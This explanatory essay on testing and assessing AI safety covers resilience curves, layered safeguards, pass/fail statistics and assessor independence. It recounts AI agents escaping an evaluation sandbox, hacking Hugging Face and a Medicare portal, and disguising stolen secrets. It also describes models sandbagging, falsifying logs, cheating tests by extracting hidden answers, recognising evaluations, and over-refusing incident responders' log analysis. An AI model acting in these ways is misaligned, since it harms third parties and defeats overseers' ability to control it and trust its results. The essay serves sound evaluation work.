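A service can fail badly for a short time or slightly for a long time. Earthquake engineers combine depth and duration in one number, which Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed in 2003 in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities*. They plotted the quality of a community's infrastructure, Q(t), as a percentage of normal. An earthquake at time t₀ pushes the curve down, and repairs bring it back to 100 per cent by time t₁. The loss is the area between the curve and the 100 per cent line:

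loss = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt, from t₀ to t₁

Dividing the loss in percentage-point hours by 100 gives the equivalent number of hours without any service. If a fault cuts a service to 40 per cent of normal for 6 hours, users lose 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 hours of function. If the service then recovers steadily over 4 more hours, the shortfall averages 30 per cent during the recovery and users lose another 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 hours, for a total of 4.8 hours. If the service instead stops completely for 3 hours and then returns at full strength, users lose 3 hours of function, which is less than in the first case even though a complete stop is more alarming.

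Very different failures can have the same area. A hospital would also lose 4.8 hours of function if its scan reader worked at 90 per cent for two days, but it might find that far easier to cope with than an afternoon without rankings. Testers should also report the lowest point and how long it lasted. They also have to choose what the curve measures. If Q(t) is the share of questions that the bank's assistant answers, an assistant that answers every question wrongly would still score 100 per cent.

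### Lost service and harm done

Suppose the leaking assistant reveals 20 customers' details an hour, and engineers need ten hours to repair it. Keeping it running during the repair would expose another 200 customers but lose no service, while switching it off would expose nobody else but lose ten hours of service. Judged by the resilience curve alone, keeping it running would be the better choice.

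The bank needs a second curve, alongside the one for service, to track the total harm so far. Total harm doesn't fall when service returns to normal, because customers' details can stay exposed. Shutting the system down cuts service to zero but stops the total harm from rising, and for many systems this is the safe way to fail.

Switching off a faulty AI system can be more dangerous than leaving it running. If a hospital turns off a tool that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue, staff read the scans in order of arrival, and a patient with a haemorrhage may wait for hours. A tool that misplaces one urgent patient in 500 could still be safer than no tool. Under NIST's MEASURE 2.6, systems should be able to fail safely, but evaluators have to work out which way of failing is safe, and that depends on what replaces the system while it is off.

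### Layered safeguards

Companies often put several safeguards in a row, so that a later one catches what an earlier one misses. If each of two layers stops 90 per cent of attacks and their failures are independent, the share that gets through both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If both layers miss exactly the same attacks, the second adds nothing and 10 per cent get through. Between these cases, the share is

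0.01 + 0.09ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 5.5 per cent, more than five times the figure for independent layers. A third layer of the same strength would reduce the share to 0.1 per cent if all three were independent, but would leave it at 10 per cent if all three missed the same attacks.

Two filters that learned from similar examples are likely to miss the same attacks. Both may fail to recognise a request in Zulu, for example. Layers can also fail together if they share a password or a server. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) describes how one stolen credential gave OpenAI's agents administrator access to several of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of linked servers) because of an old configuration error. The boundaries between those clusters therefore did not work as separate layers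 of defence.

An intruder who gets past preventive controls may also be able to interfere with detection. When agents broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure on 19 July, the passwords and keys they read included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI concluded that each security objective needs several overlapping controls that do not depend on one another.

### Switching things off on purpose

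Testers can measure whether two filters fail together by sending the same 1,000 attacks to each filter separately and counting the attacks that both miss. If each filter misses 100, about ten shared misses would be expected if the failures were independent. Eighty would mean that the second filter is a poor backup, because it stops only 20 of the 100 attacks that the first misses. A test of the complete system doesn't show which filter stopped an attack.

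Engineers can also disable a component deliberately and watch what happens. Netflix made this practice well known around 2011 with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down the company's servers at random. On a test copy of the bank's assistant, engineers could turn off the input filter to see whether the output filter and the fraud team catch the leak. They could also cut the feed from the monitoring program and time how long it takes anyone to notice.

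Organisations also need to test how their staff respond to an incident. In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented incident, which is cheap and quickly shows whether anyone knows who is authorised to shut the system down. In a live drill, testers plant a harmless imitation of an attack, ideally when few staff are on duty, and time the response. A few successful drills are limited evidence. Even if staff pass 20 drills out of 20, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent (the upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval).

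Drills also need a count of false alarms, because an engineer who is woken five times a night will start ignoring the monitor, even if it did very well on time to detect until then.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal evaluation called ExploitGym, which tests how well models exploit software flaws. OpenAI was running it with some safeguards turned off. The agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions.

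According to OpenAI, the agents first extracted internal data from one of Hugging Face's production machines at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. They ran their first command on a production machine at 16:07, and went from controlling one machine to having administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's security team cut their network access on Monday 13 July, and the last action in its reconstruction was at 14:14 UTC. The intrusion therefore lasted about 58 hours. Hugging Face's timeline covers four and a half days because it starts on 9 July, when the agents were still preparing the attack on other companies' computers.

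It's less clear when Hugging Face detected the intrusion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, puts the end of the attack two days after detection, which would put detection on Saturday. But Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday. Both could be right if the first alerts came on Saturday but nobody understood them until Monday. According to noze, several security tools had raised alerts, but nobody gave them enough priority or connected them during the attack. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

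The extent of the harm depends on what is counted. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the hacking tests. OpenAI reports that its agents also ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They had permission to change some of Hugging Face's software, although Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes. Its disclosure mentions no outage, so its service curve may have stayed near 100 per cent all weekend while the harm curve rose.

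The agents had disguised their traffic, which made the clean-up harder. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that responders later recovered by decoding the traffic. Responders can't revoke a password if they don't know it was stolen, so a resilience test could check whether they can find secrets hidden this way.

The other problem was that safeguards on leading commercial models blocked Hugging Face's requests to analyse the attack logs, because the logs contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and did in hours what would usually have taken days. Tests for wrong refusals rarely include an incident responder submitting a log full of malicious code, and this case is a good reason to add one. A company can also rehearse responding to an incident without its usual AI tools.

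### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's responders had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw an agent using a shared software server as a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Evaluators who tested only the monitoring tool would have recorded a success, because the tool detected the activity.

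The agents' activity then overloaded the server, which went down late on 4 July. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, repaired the flaw they knew about and had a rebuilt server running about a day after the outage began. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuilt server had come online, agents used it to reach the internet again. A resilience curve would show a fast recovery. Testers would have had to attack the repaired server before the agents did to find out whether the recovery was also safe.

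The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders didn't start stopping them until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying host machine and created a new administrator account. Responders deleted the account early the next morning. They reported that all work with the research models involved had been shut down by 23 July, but then found one more version running and stopped it on 29 July. OpenAI therefore took between a few hours and ten days to contain the failure, depending on what counts as containment.

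OpenAI still didn't know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face when it contacted the company on 17 July, as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July it contacted Hugging Face again about Hugging Face credentials it had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the attacker had used them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), that is how OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI informed Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

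OpenAI has since set a target for its monitors, which read models' reasoning as well as their actions, to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they should pause the work. A total of one hour would be much faster than five and a half, and well within the 13 hours the agents needed at Hugging Face. OpenAI also claims that these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew what the agents had done, and its staff let the run continue after the alert in June.

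Most of this chronology relies on OpenAI's own account. Its outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, examined only 7 to 13 July, at the company's request, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings of May, June and early July, and the response on 19 July.

### The Medicare portal

The Medicare incident seems to have done less harm, but OpenAI took much longer to notice and report it. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got round blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and reached non-public files. The material it reached included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent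 had accessed patient records. Services Australia, which runs the portal, says the agent also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still checking in September.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the government's security systems did not detect the intrusion and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wants investigators to find out why. OpenAI found it in mid-August during a review of older activity prompted by the Hugging Face attack. No one knew there was an intrusion to contain, so the access probably ended when the agent finished its task.

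OpenAI notified the agency on 10 September, 84 days after the access. It took about 58 days to discover the access and about 26 more to send the notice. Better monitoring could have shortened the first period. OpenAI chose to wait during the second, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

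The notice was an email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September, told Australia's signals intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 96 days after the access. A rehearsal with a dummy email would have exposed this weakness with very little effort.

| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| First access until the victim knew | At most about 2½ days | 85 days, through OpenAI's email |
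| First access until OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | 9 days | About 8 weeks |
| OpenAI's discovery until it told the victim | Same day | Nearly 4 weeks |

The difference in the last row may have arisen because Hugging Face had already published its disclosure and was comparing evidence with OpenAI when the link emerged, whereas nobody in Canberra was looking for an intruder.

### What incident records add, and what they leave out

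Before a release, testers can examine only the situations they think of. Incident records also cover situations nobody planned, including the behaviour of tired staff and the effects on outsiders. For example, few testers would have predicted that agents in separate tests would leave one another messages on a software server.

Investigators can also use records to find what provokes a failure. No OpenAI model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of those that the agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Testers who want to provoke this behaviour can include impossible tasks, and developers can remove them from tests meant to measure something else.

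An incident, like the Astra simulation, shows how models behave in only one setting. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level when they ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's coding product. The attack is therefore weak evidence of how a customer's coding assistant will behave.

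Under-reporting is a more serious problem because it can reverse a comparison. Suppose one company has 100 incidents, finds 80 and publishes all 80. Another has 200, finds 40 and publishes 20. The second company appears to have a quarter as many incidents as the first, when it actually had twice as many.

Average detection times are also misleading because they leave out incidents that nobody has found, just as average break times can leave out unsuccessful teams. If OpenAI had calculated its average at the end of July 2026, it would have left out the Medicare case, which was already six weeks old. Publication rules can add to the delay. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, together with six reports. The Medicare case was not among them, and Tom's Hardware suggests this was because incidents affecting third parties go on what OpenAI calls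 its "Slow Track".

Companies can estimate how many incidents they have missed by having two teams search the same logs separately. If one team finds 60 incidents and the other finds 50, with 40 in common, the second team has found two thirds of the first team's incidents. If its 50 incidents are also two thirds of the total, there are about 75 incidents, including about five that both teams missed. This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. If both teams overlook the same kind of incident, the true number is higher.

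On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also points to stronger safeguards and the detailed reports it has published. No court has ruled on the claims.

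Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Those losses of control are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The count is high partly because OpenAI searched its past records, and a developer that never looked could truthfully report none. Until other developers publish their own counts and the number of runs they searched, nobody can tell from this figure whether OpenAI loses control of its agents more often than they do.

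## What a passed test shows

Suppose the bank repairs its help assistant and tests it with 300 new requests for other customers' details. The assistant refuses them all, and the manager concludes that it is safe enough to go back online. Her conclusion depends on five premises:

- The testers ran enough trials.
- The tests resembled real use.
- The testers pushed the assistant hard enough.
- The assistant behaved as it would have done with nobody watching.
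- The version they tested is the one customers will use.

If any of these is false, the assistant could pass the test and still leak data every day.

### How many clean trials are enough

If the assistant leaks in a share p of cases and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

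(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit it to the Canadian statistician Hanley and recommend it to surgeons. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of a damaged blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. The approximation works even for small samples. For the 20 successful drills, it gives 15 per cent, close to the exact bound of about 14 per cent.

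The bank's 300 clean trials are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 1 per cent, which would mean 10,000 failures a day for a service with a million daily uses. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the testers would need three million clean trials. The acceptable bound depends on how much harm each failure does, since 10,000 bad restaurant tips do less harm than ten fatal drug doses.

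Repeated tries at the same request don't count as independent trials, so 60 requests tried five times each could leave the bound as high as 5 per cent. The bound also applies to requests like those in the sample. An attacker doesn't choose requests at random, so if 1 per cent of requests work, he will look for the ones that do.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds when upper bounds are used in further calculations. Suppose engineers test ten parts of a system separately, 300 times each, and see no failures. The upper bound on each part's failure rate is about 1 per cent, and adding the ten bounds suggests that the parts could together fail in 10 per cent of uses. The correct joint bound is about 1 per cent, because a combined rate of 10 per cent would almost certainly have produced failures in the tests.

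The bound can also distort comparisons. If an old assistant leaked in 3 of 1,000 trials and a new one in none of 100, a manager who compared the old one's observed rate of 0.3 per cent with the new one's bound of 3 per cent would keep the old one, although nothing in the data suggests that it is better. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the result with everything else that is known, and being "candid" rather than conservative. This takes judgement, because even two standard starting assumptions meant to express ignorance give different average estimates, 0.33 and 0.17 per cent, for the same 300 clean trials. For attack tests, the outside knowledge is discouraging, because by December 2025 the AI Security Institute had found a way round the safeguards of every system it had tested.

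The rule of three also applies to attack time. If a team breaks a safeguard at a constant rate of r times an hour, the chance that it fails to break the safeguard in 40 hours is e^(−40r). This chance falls to 5 per cent when r is 3/40, or 0.075 breaks an hour. So a safeguard that withstood a 40-hour attack could still be one that takes about 13 hours to break on average. The bound doesn't hold for later hours if the team breaks safeguards faster as it learns.

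### Whether the tests resembled real use

Suppose all 300 of the bank's requests were single questions, but 5 per cent of real customers have long conversations with the assistant. The test puts no upper limit on the failure rate in long conversations. The overall failure rate could therefore be as high as 6 per cent, if the assistant failed in all of the long conversations and 1 per cent of the short ones.

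OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how some of the company's staff used a model trained for long-running work, and it failed in ways that its pre-release tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Anthropic made a related point about chatbots in a paper of 13 November 2026, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may handle a single request properly but give harmful information after a user has gradually changed the context, so refusal rates on single prompts can overstate how safe the model is.

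Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much beyond the specific settings tested. Assessors can reduce the problem by drawing their test cases from records of real use and listing the kinds of use they left out. A developer can also directly measure how a model's behaviour differs between tests and real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar real situations. The test measured whether an agent heeds warnings it comes across during a task, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

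All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The test therefore understated their performance, whereas most people worry about tests that overstate it. The test cases only approximately matched the real cases, and six models is a small sample. But the gaps varied by 27 points, so assessors couldn't correct the scores by adding the same amount to each, and a ranking of models based on the test could be wrong.

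### Whether the testers tried hard enough

A model that fails a test for a dangerous ability may lack that ability, or the testers may not have brought it out. The AI Security Institute wrote that, even with better prompts, extra training and supporting software, it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get close to what a well-motivated attacker could achieve.

Prompts that work on one model can fail on another. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Each model read a transcript and answered questions about it, such as whether the interaction seemed to have arisen naturally. An earlier study had chosen five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Li and colleagues instead used a fifth of the transcripts to search for the best questions for each model,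 then checked those questions on the rest. This clearly raised the measured ability of some models, but made almost no difference for GPT-5.4. Some questions that were very good for one model did little better than chance on another, and nobody could have known in advance which models the earlier study's questions suited.

Testers may also have too little time to adapt their methods. NPR reports that SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra before release, although at least 20 are often necessary according to a voluntary standard for evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who can use only the public version of a model may mistake its safeguards for a lack of ability, and that usage limits may prevent them from running enough trials.

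More effort won't necessarily help if the model is holding back. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model learned that a high score would prevent its deployment. The released version deliberately underperformed in 10.8 per cent of samples, although nobody had given it a reason to want deployment.

Assessors can search for the best prompts separately for each model, read its reasoning for signs that it is holding back, and include some tasks they know it can do. They should also report how much effort they put in. A low score after four days with one set of prompts is a lower limit on the model's ability, and a developer who wants to rely on it should leave a wide margin.

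### Three scores for one model

Testers also have to decide how to treat a model that cheats. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its set of more than 100 software tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). METR uses the results to calculate a *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

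Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. The time horizon depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
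|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

If a company had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol would have passed under the usual rule and failed under the other two.

Each rule has a drawback. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may hide an ability, because Sol might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting it as a success credits the model with a different skill from the one the task was meant to measure. Leaving it out removes the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Testers can reduce some of the difficulty by choosing a rule before they see the results and also publishing the scores under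 the other two rules. Closing the loopholes and running the tasks again would be more thorough.

All three figures measure capability, the focus of METR's testing, rather than propensity. METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, so the conclusion depends partly on the developer's own figures.

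### Models that recognise tests

The simulation awareness that complicated the Astra results is one form of *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, a passed test makes it look safer than it is. Evaluation awareness can also inflate ability scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted the answers.

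Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that a model's awareness of being tested can grow during training. They studied a stage of o3's training that was meant to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training included no such tests. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero. The researchers also measured a broader habit, reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the work, which increased on both kinds of test. It also increased in tasks where the length of the model's reasoning barely changed, so longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the rise.

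Results from 2026 suggest that newer models recognise tests more easily. Li and colleagues asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model companies scored higher than that company's older ones. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that a test which seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

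It is less clear how much awareness changes behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen saw no significant change when they told models that they were being tested. When they also described what the test measured, success rates rose if the description was correct and fell if it was wrong. Without these hints, the models succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they worked out the test's purpose, and in 22.8 per cent when they mistook it for a test of resistance to prompt injection. These mistakes may explain why the test made the models look worse than they were.

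In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) found a large effect in the other direction. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs of one task. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7 per cent. For Fable 5.1, the previous model, the rates were 57 and 53 per cent. The experiment took a few days and used only that task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the OpenAI study, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark was measuring.

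Assessors often estimate a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often it mentions the test, but models can recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tested six open-weight models on questions about honesty. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers gave no sign of awareness. The models' internal activity still differed between test prompts and ordinary ones, and this difference was almost unrelated to what the models wrote. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16 per cent of samples, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. This drop could mean that GPT-5.6 Sol recognises tests less often, or only that it mentions them less often.

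The same doubt affects good results. In one of the tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe, a model records measurements above a permitted limit and can falsify the log. Late in its capabilities training, o3 misbehaved in 95.2 per cent of samples. By its release, this had fallen to 0.7 per cent, and its rate of reasoning about graders and monitors had fallen from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. The researchers can't yet tell whether o3 learned to behave or learned not to write down its reasoning about being watched.

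Given this uncertainty, METR finds Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI's ability to catch it suggests that it would also catch worse behaviour. A future model that cheated openly much less might worry METR more, since it could have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that test results alone can't settle the question, and that outsiders need deep access to the company's internal systems to do so. This is its response to the complaint a developer might make, that it can't win if good behaviour counts against its model too. Mallen told NPR there is now fairly strong evidence that current AI systems are not gaming their tasks for the sake of any very long-term goal.

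The most useful thing an assessor can do is measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, as well as how often that awareness occurs, by running the same scenarios with and without cues that they are tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes its figures on frequency from Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2. Using readings of the model's internal activity, Anthropic linked awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

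Assessors can also recalculate the bound using only the trials in which the system didn't mention being tested. If the bank's assistant had written about being in a test in 240 of its 300 clean trials, only 60 would remain as possible evidence of how it behaves unobserved, and the rule of three would give a bound of 5 per cent instead of 1. The bound should be higher still if the assistant had recognised some of those 60 as tests without saying so. When too few trials remain, an assessor can decline to give a verdict. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to give one for an Anthropic model because its output referred so often to being tested.

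### Changes that void a result

Even a sound test covers only the version the testers used, and configuration drift can make the result outdated within days. Assessors should therefore record exactly what they tested. METR, for example, stated that it had used both the final version of Sol and a "railfree" one. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to the tested version after the developer replaces it, so that others can repeat the test.

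Retesting everything after each small change would be impractical. Which results need repeating depends on what changed:

| Change | Results that lapse | Results that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Further training of the model | Capability, propensity and refusals | Tests of a separate input filter |
| A new tool, such as web search | Capability, propensity and resistance to prompt injection | Knowledge tests without tools |
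| A looser output filter | Attack success rate and time to break | Capability with all safeguards off |
| A newly published jailbreak | Attack success rate and time to break | The failure rate for ordinary users who don't try it |
| Ten times as many users | The expected number of failures a day | The failure rate per use, if the new users resemble the old ones |

In the last two rows, the system itself has not changed, so a company that retests only after its own updates would miss these cases. The AI Security Institute also says that new software for running agents, released by outsiders, could justify another test.

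### Stating the assumptions in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes evaluations as the "empirical backbone" of safety cases for AI. It also gives an example of how evaluations can fail in that role, in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 recognised a test and decided not to misbehave. A safety case that used this result would need separate evidence that the model behaves the same way outside tests.

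Suppose customers send the bank's assistant 200 requests a day like those in the test. With a failure rate of up to 1 per cent, it could leak two customers' details a day. The bank's safety case might claim that this is tolerable for the next six months, because the assistant can see only postal addresses and the fraud team reviews every conversation within a day. It would then list what the claim assumes and what would end it:

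- **Trials:** the testers tried 300 different requests once each and saw no leak. A single confirmed leak in use reopens the case.
- **Use:** the requests came from last month's conversations, nearly all of them short. The claim lapses if more than 1 per cent of conversations run past ten messages.
- **Effort:** two specialists also attacked the assistant for 40 hours without success. The claim lapses when someone publishes a new kind of jailbreak that works on the same model.
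- **Observation:** the assistant behaved the same way with and without signs that it was in a test. The bank repeats this check for every new model.
- **Version:** the model, instructions, filter and access rights match the recorded ones. Any change suspends the claim until someone has decided which tests to repeat.

A sceptic can now challenge a particular line. She might accept the 300 trials but point out that 40 hours of testing without a successful attack are still consistent with a rate as high as 0.075 successful attacks an hour, which is far too many if the attacker can try for a month. The bank would then have to test for longer, limit the number of attempts or show that a successful attack would do little damage.

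People may write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case was full of errors and had missed the hazards that caused the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI company that has already announced a release date faces a similar temptation, so someone with no stake in the release should try to refute the case before the company relies on it.

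## Independence of assessors

The bank now needs someone with no stake in the release to look for flaws in its safety case. Its compliance staff are employees, and a security firm it hires will want another contract. Even a university group that works for free may rely on the bank for access to the assistant. *Independence* is freedom from ties that give an assessor a stake in the result or give the assessed company power over the assessor. All three candidates have such ties, so a reader of an assessment has to ask which ties the assessor has and how much they matter.

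### Five ties between assessor and company

- **Appointment:** who chooses the assessor, and who can dismiss it? A bank that chooses for itself can pick a firm known for gentle reports.
- **Payment:** who pays, does the fee depend on the result, and how much of the assessor's income comes from this one client?
- **Equity:** do the assessor's staff own shares in the company? A tester with $200,000 of shares loses $10,000 if her report lowers the price by 5 per cent.
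- **Questions:** who decides what to test and what counts as a failure? Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence described the standard practice as one in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. An outsider who only runs the company's own questions changes the second half of that.
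- **Future jobs:** who may later hire whom? A tester may hope to join the company or may have just left it.

Some companies call their internal audit teams independent because these teams don't report to the people who build the product. Brundage and colleagues don't consider this separation enough to give outsiders credible assurance.

How much an assessor's independence matters depends on the purpose of the assessment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists three purposes of outside assessments in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*: confirming a company's claims, adding methodological independence and supplementing the company's expertise. A company that lacks expertise in viruses can use a virologist's advice even if she owns its shares, but if she is hired to confirm the company's claims about viruses, her shares give the public a reason to doubt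 her.

### How much a pass is worth

Suppose a reader is 70 per cent sure that an AI system is safe. An assessor who passes 95 per cent of safe systems and 20 per cent of unsafe ones then passes it. By Bayes' rule, the reader's belief that it is safe should rise to

(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.665 / 0.725 ≈ 92 per cent.

If the assessor passes 60 per cent of unsafe systems, the last term in the denominator is 0.18 instead of 0.06, and belief rises only to about 79 per cent.

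The company's power to choose can have a similar effect even if every assessor is honest. Suppose it privately hires three strict assessors, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of passing an unsafe system, and publishes only a favourable report. The chance that at least one passes an unsafe system is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent.

| Source of the pass | Unsafe systems that get a pass | Reader's belief after a pass |
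|---|---|---|
| Strict assessor | 20% | 92% |
| Strict or lenient, with equal probability | 40% | 85% |
| Most favourable of three strict assessors | 49% | 83% |
| Lenient assessor | 60% | 79% |
| Assessor who passes 95% of all systems | 95% | 70% |

The second row shows that honest assessors have a reason to disclose their finances. If readers can't tell that a strict assessor is strict, a pass from it raises their belief by about 15 percentage points instead of 22, about a third less.

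A bad verdict is more believable from a lenient assessor than from a strict one. If the strict assessor fails the system, the reader's belief that it is safe drops to about 13 per cent. If the lenient assessor passes 99 per cent of safe systems, a fail from it lowers that belief to about 6 per cent, because it rarely fails a safe system. METR relies on OpenAI for access to its models, which could make it lenient, so its unflattering findings about GPT-5.6 Sol are somewhat more credible.

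The formula includes only the pass rates, so incompetence has the same effect as bias. If an assessor misses 60 per cent of unsafe systems because it had only four days and a public login, its pass is worth no more than one from an assessor who deliberately ignored problems in the same share. The remedies differ, however, because more time and better staff help an incompetent assessor, while a biased one may use them to write a more convincing report.

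### Why a tie should lower belief

The argument against relying on dependent assessors has four premises:

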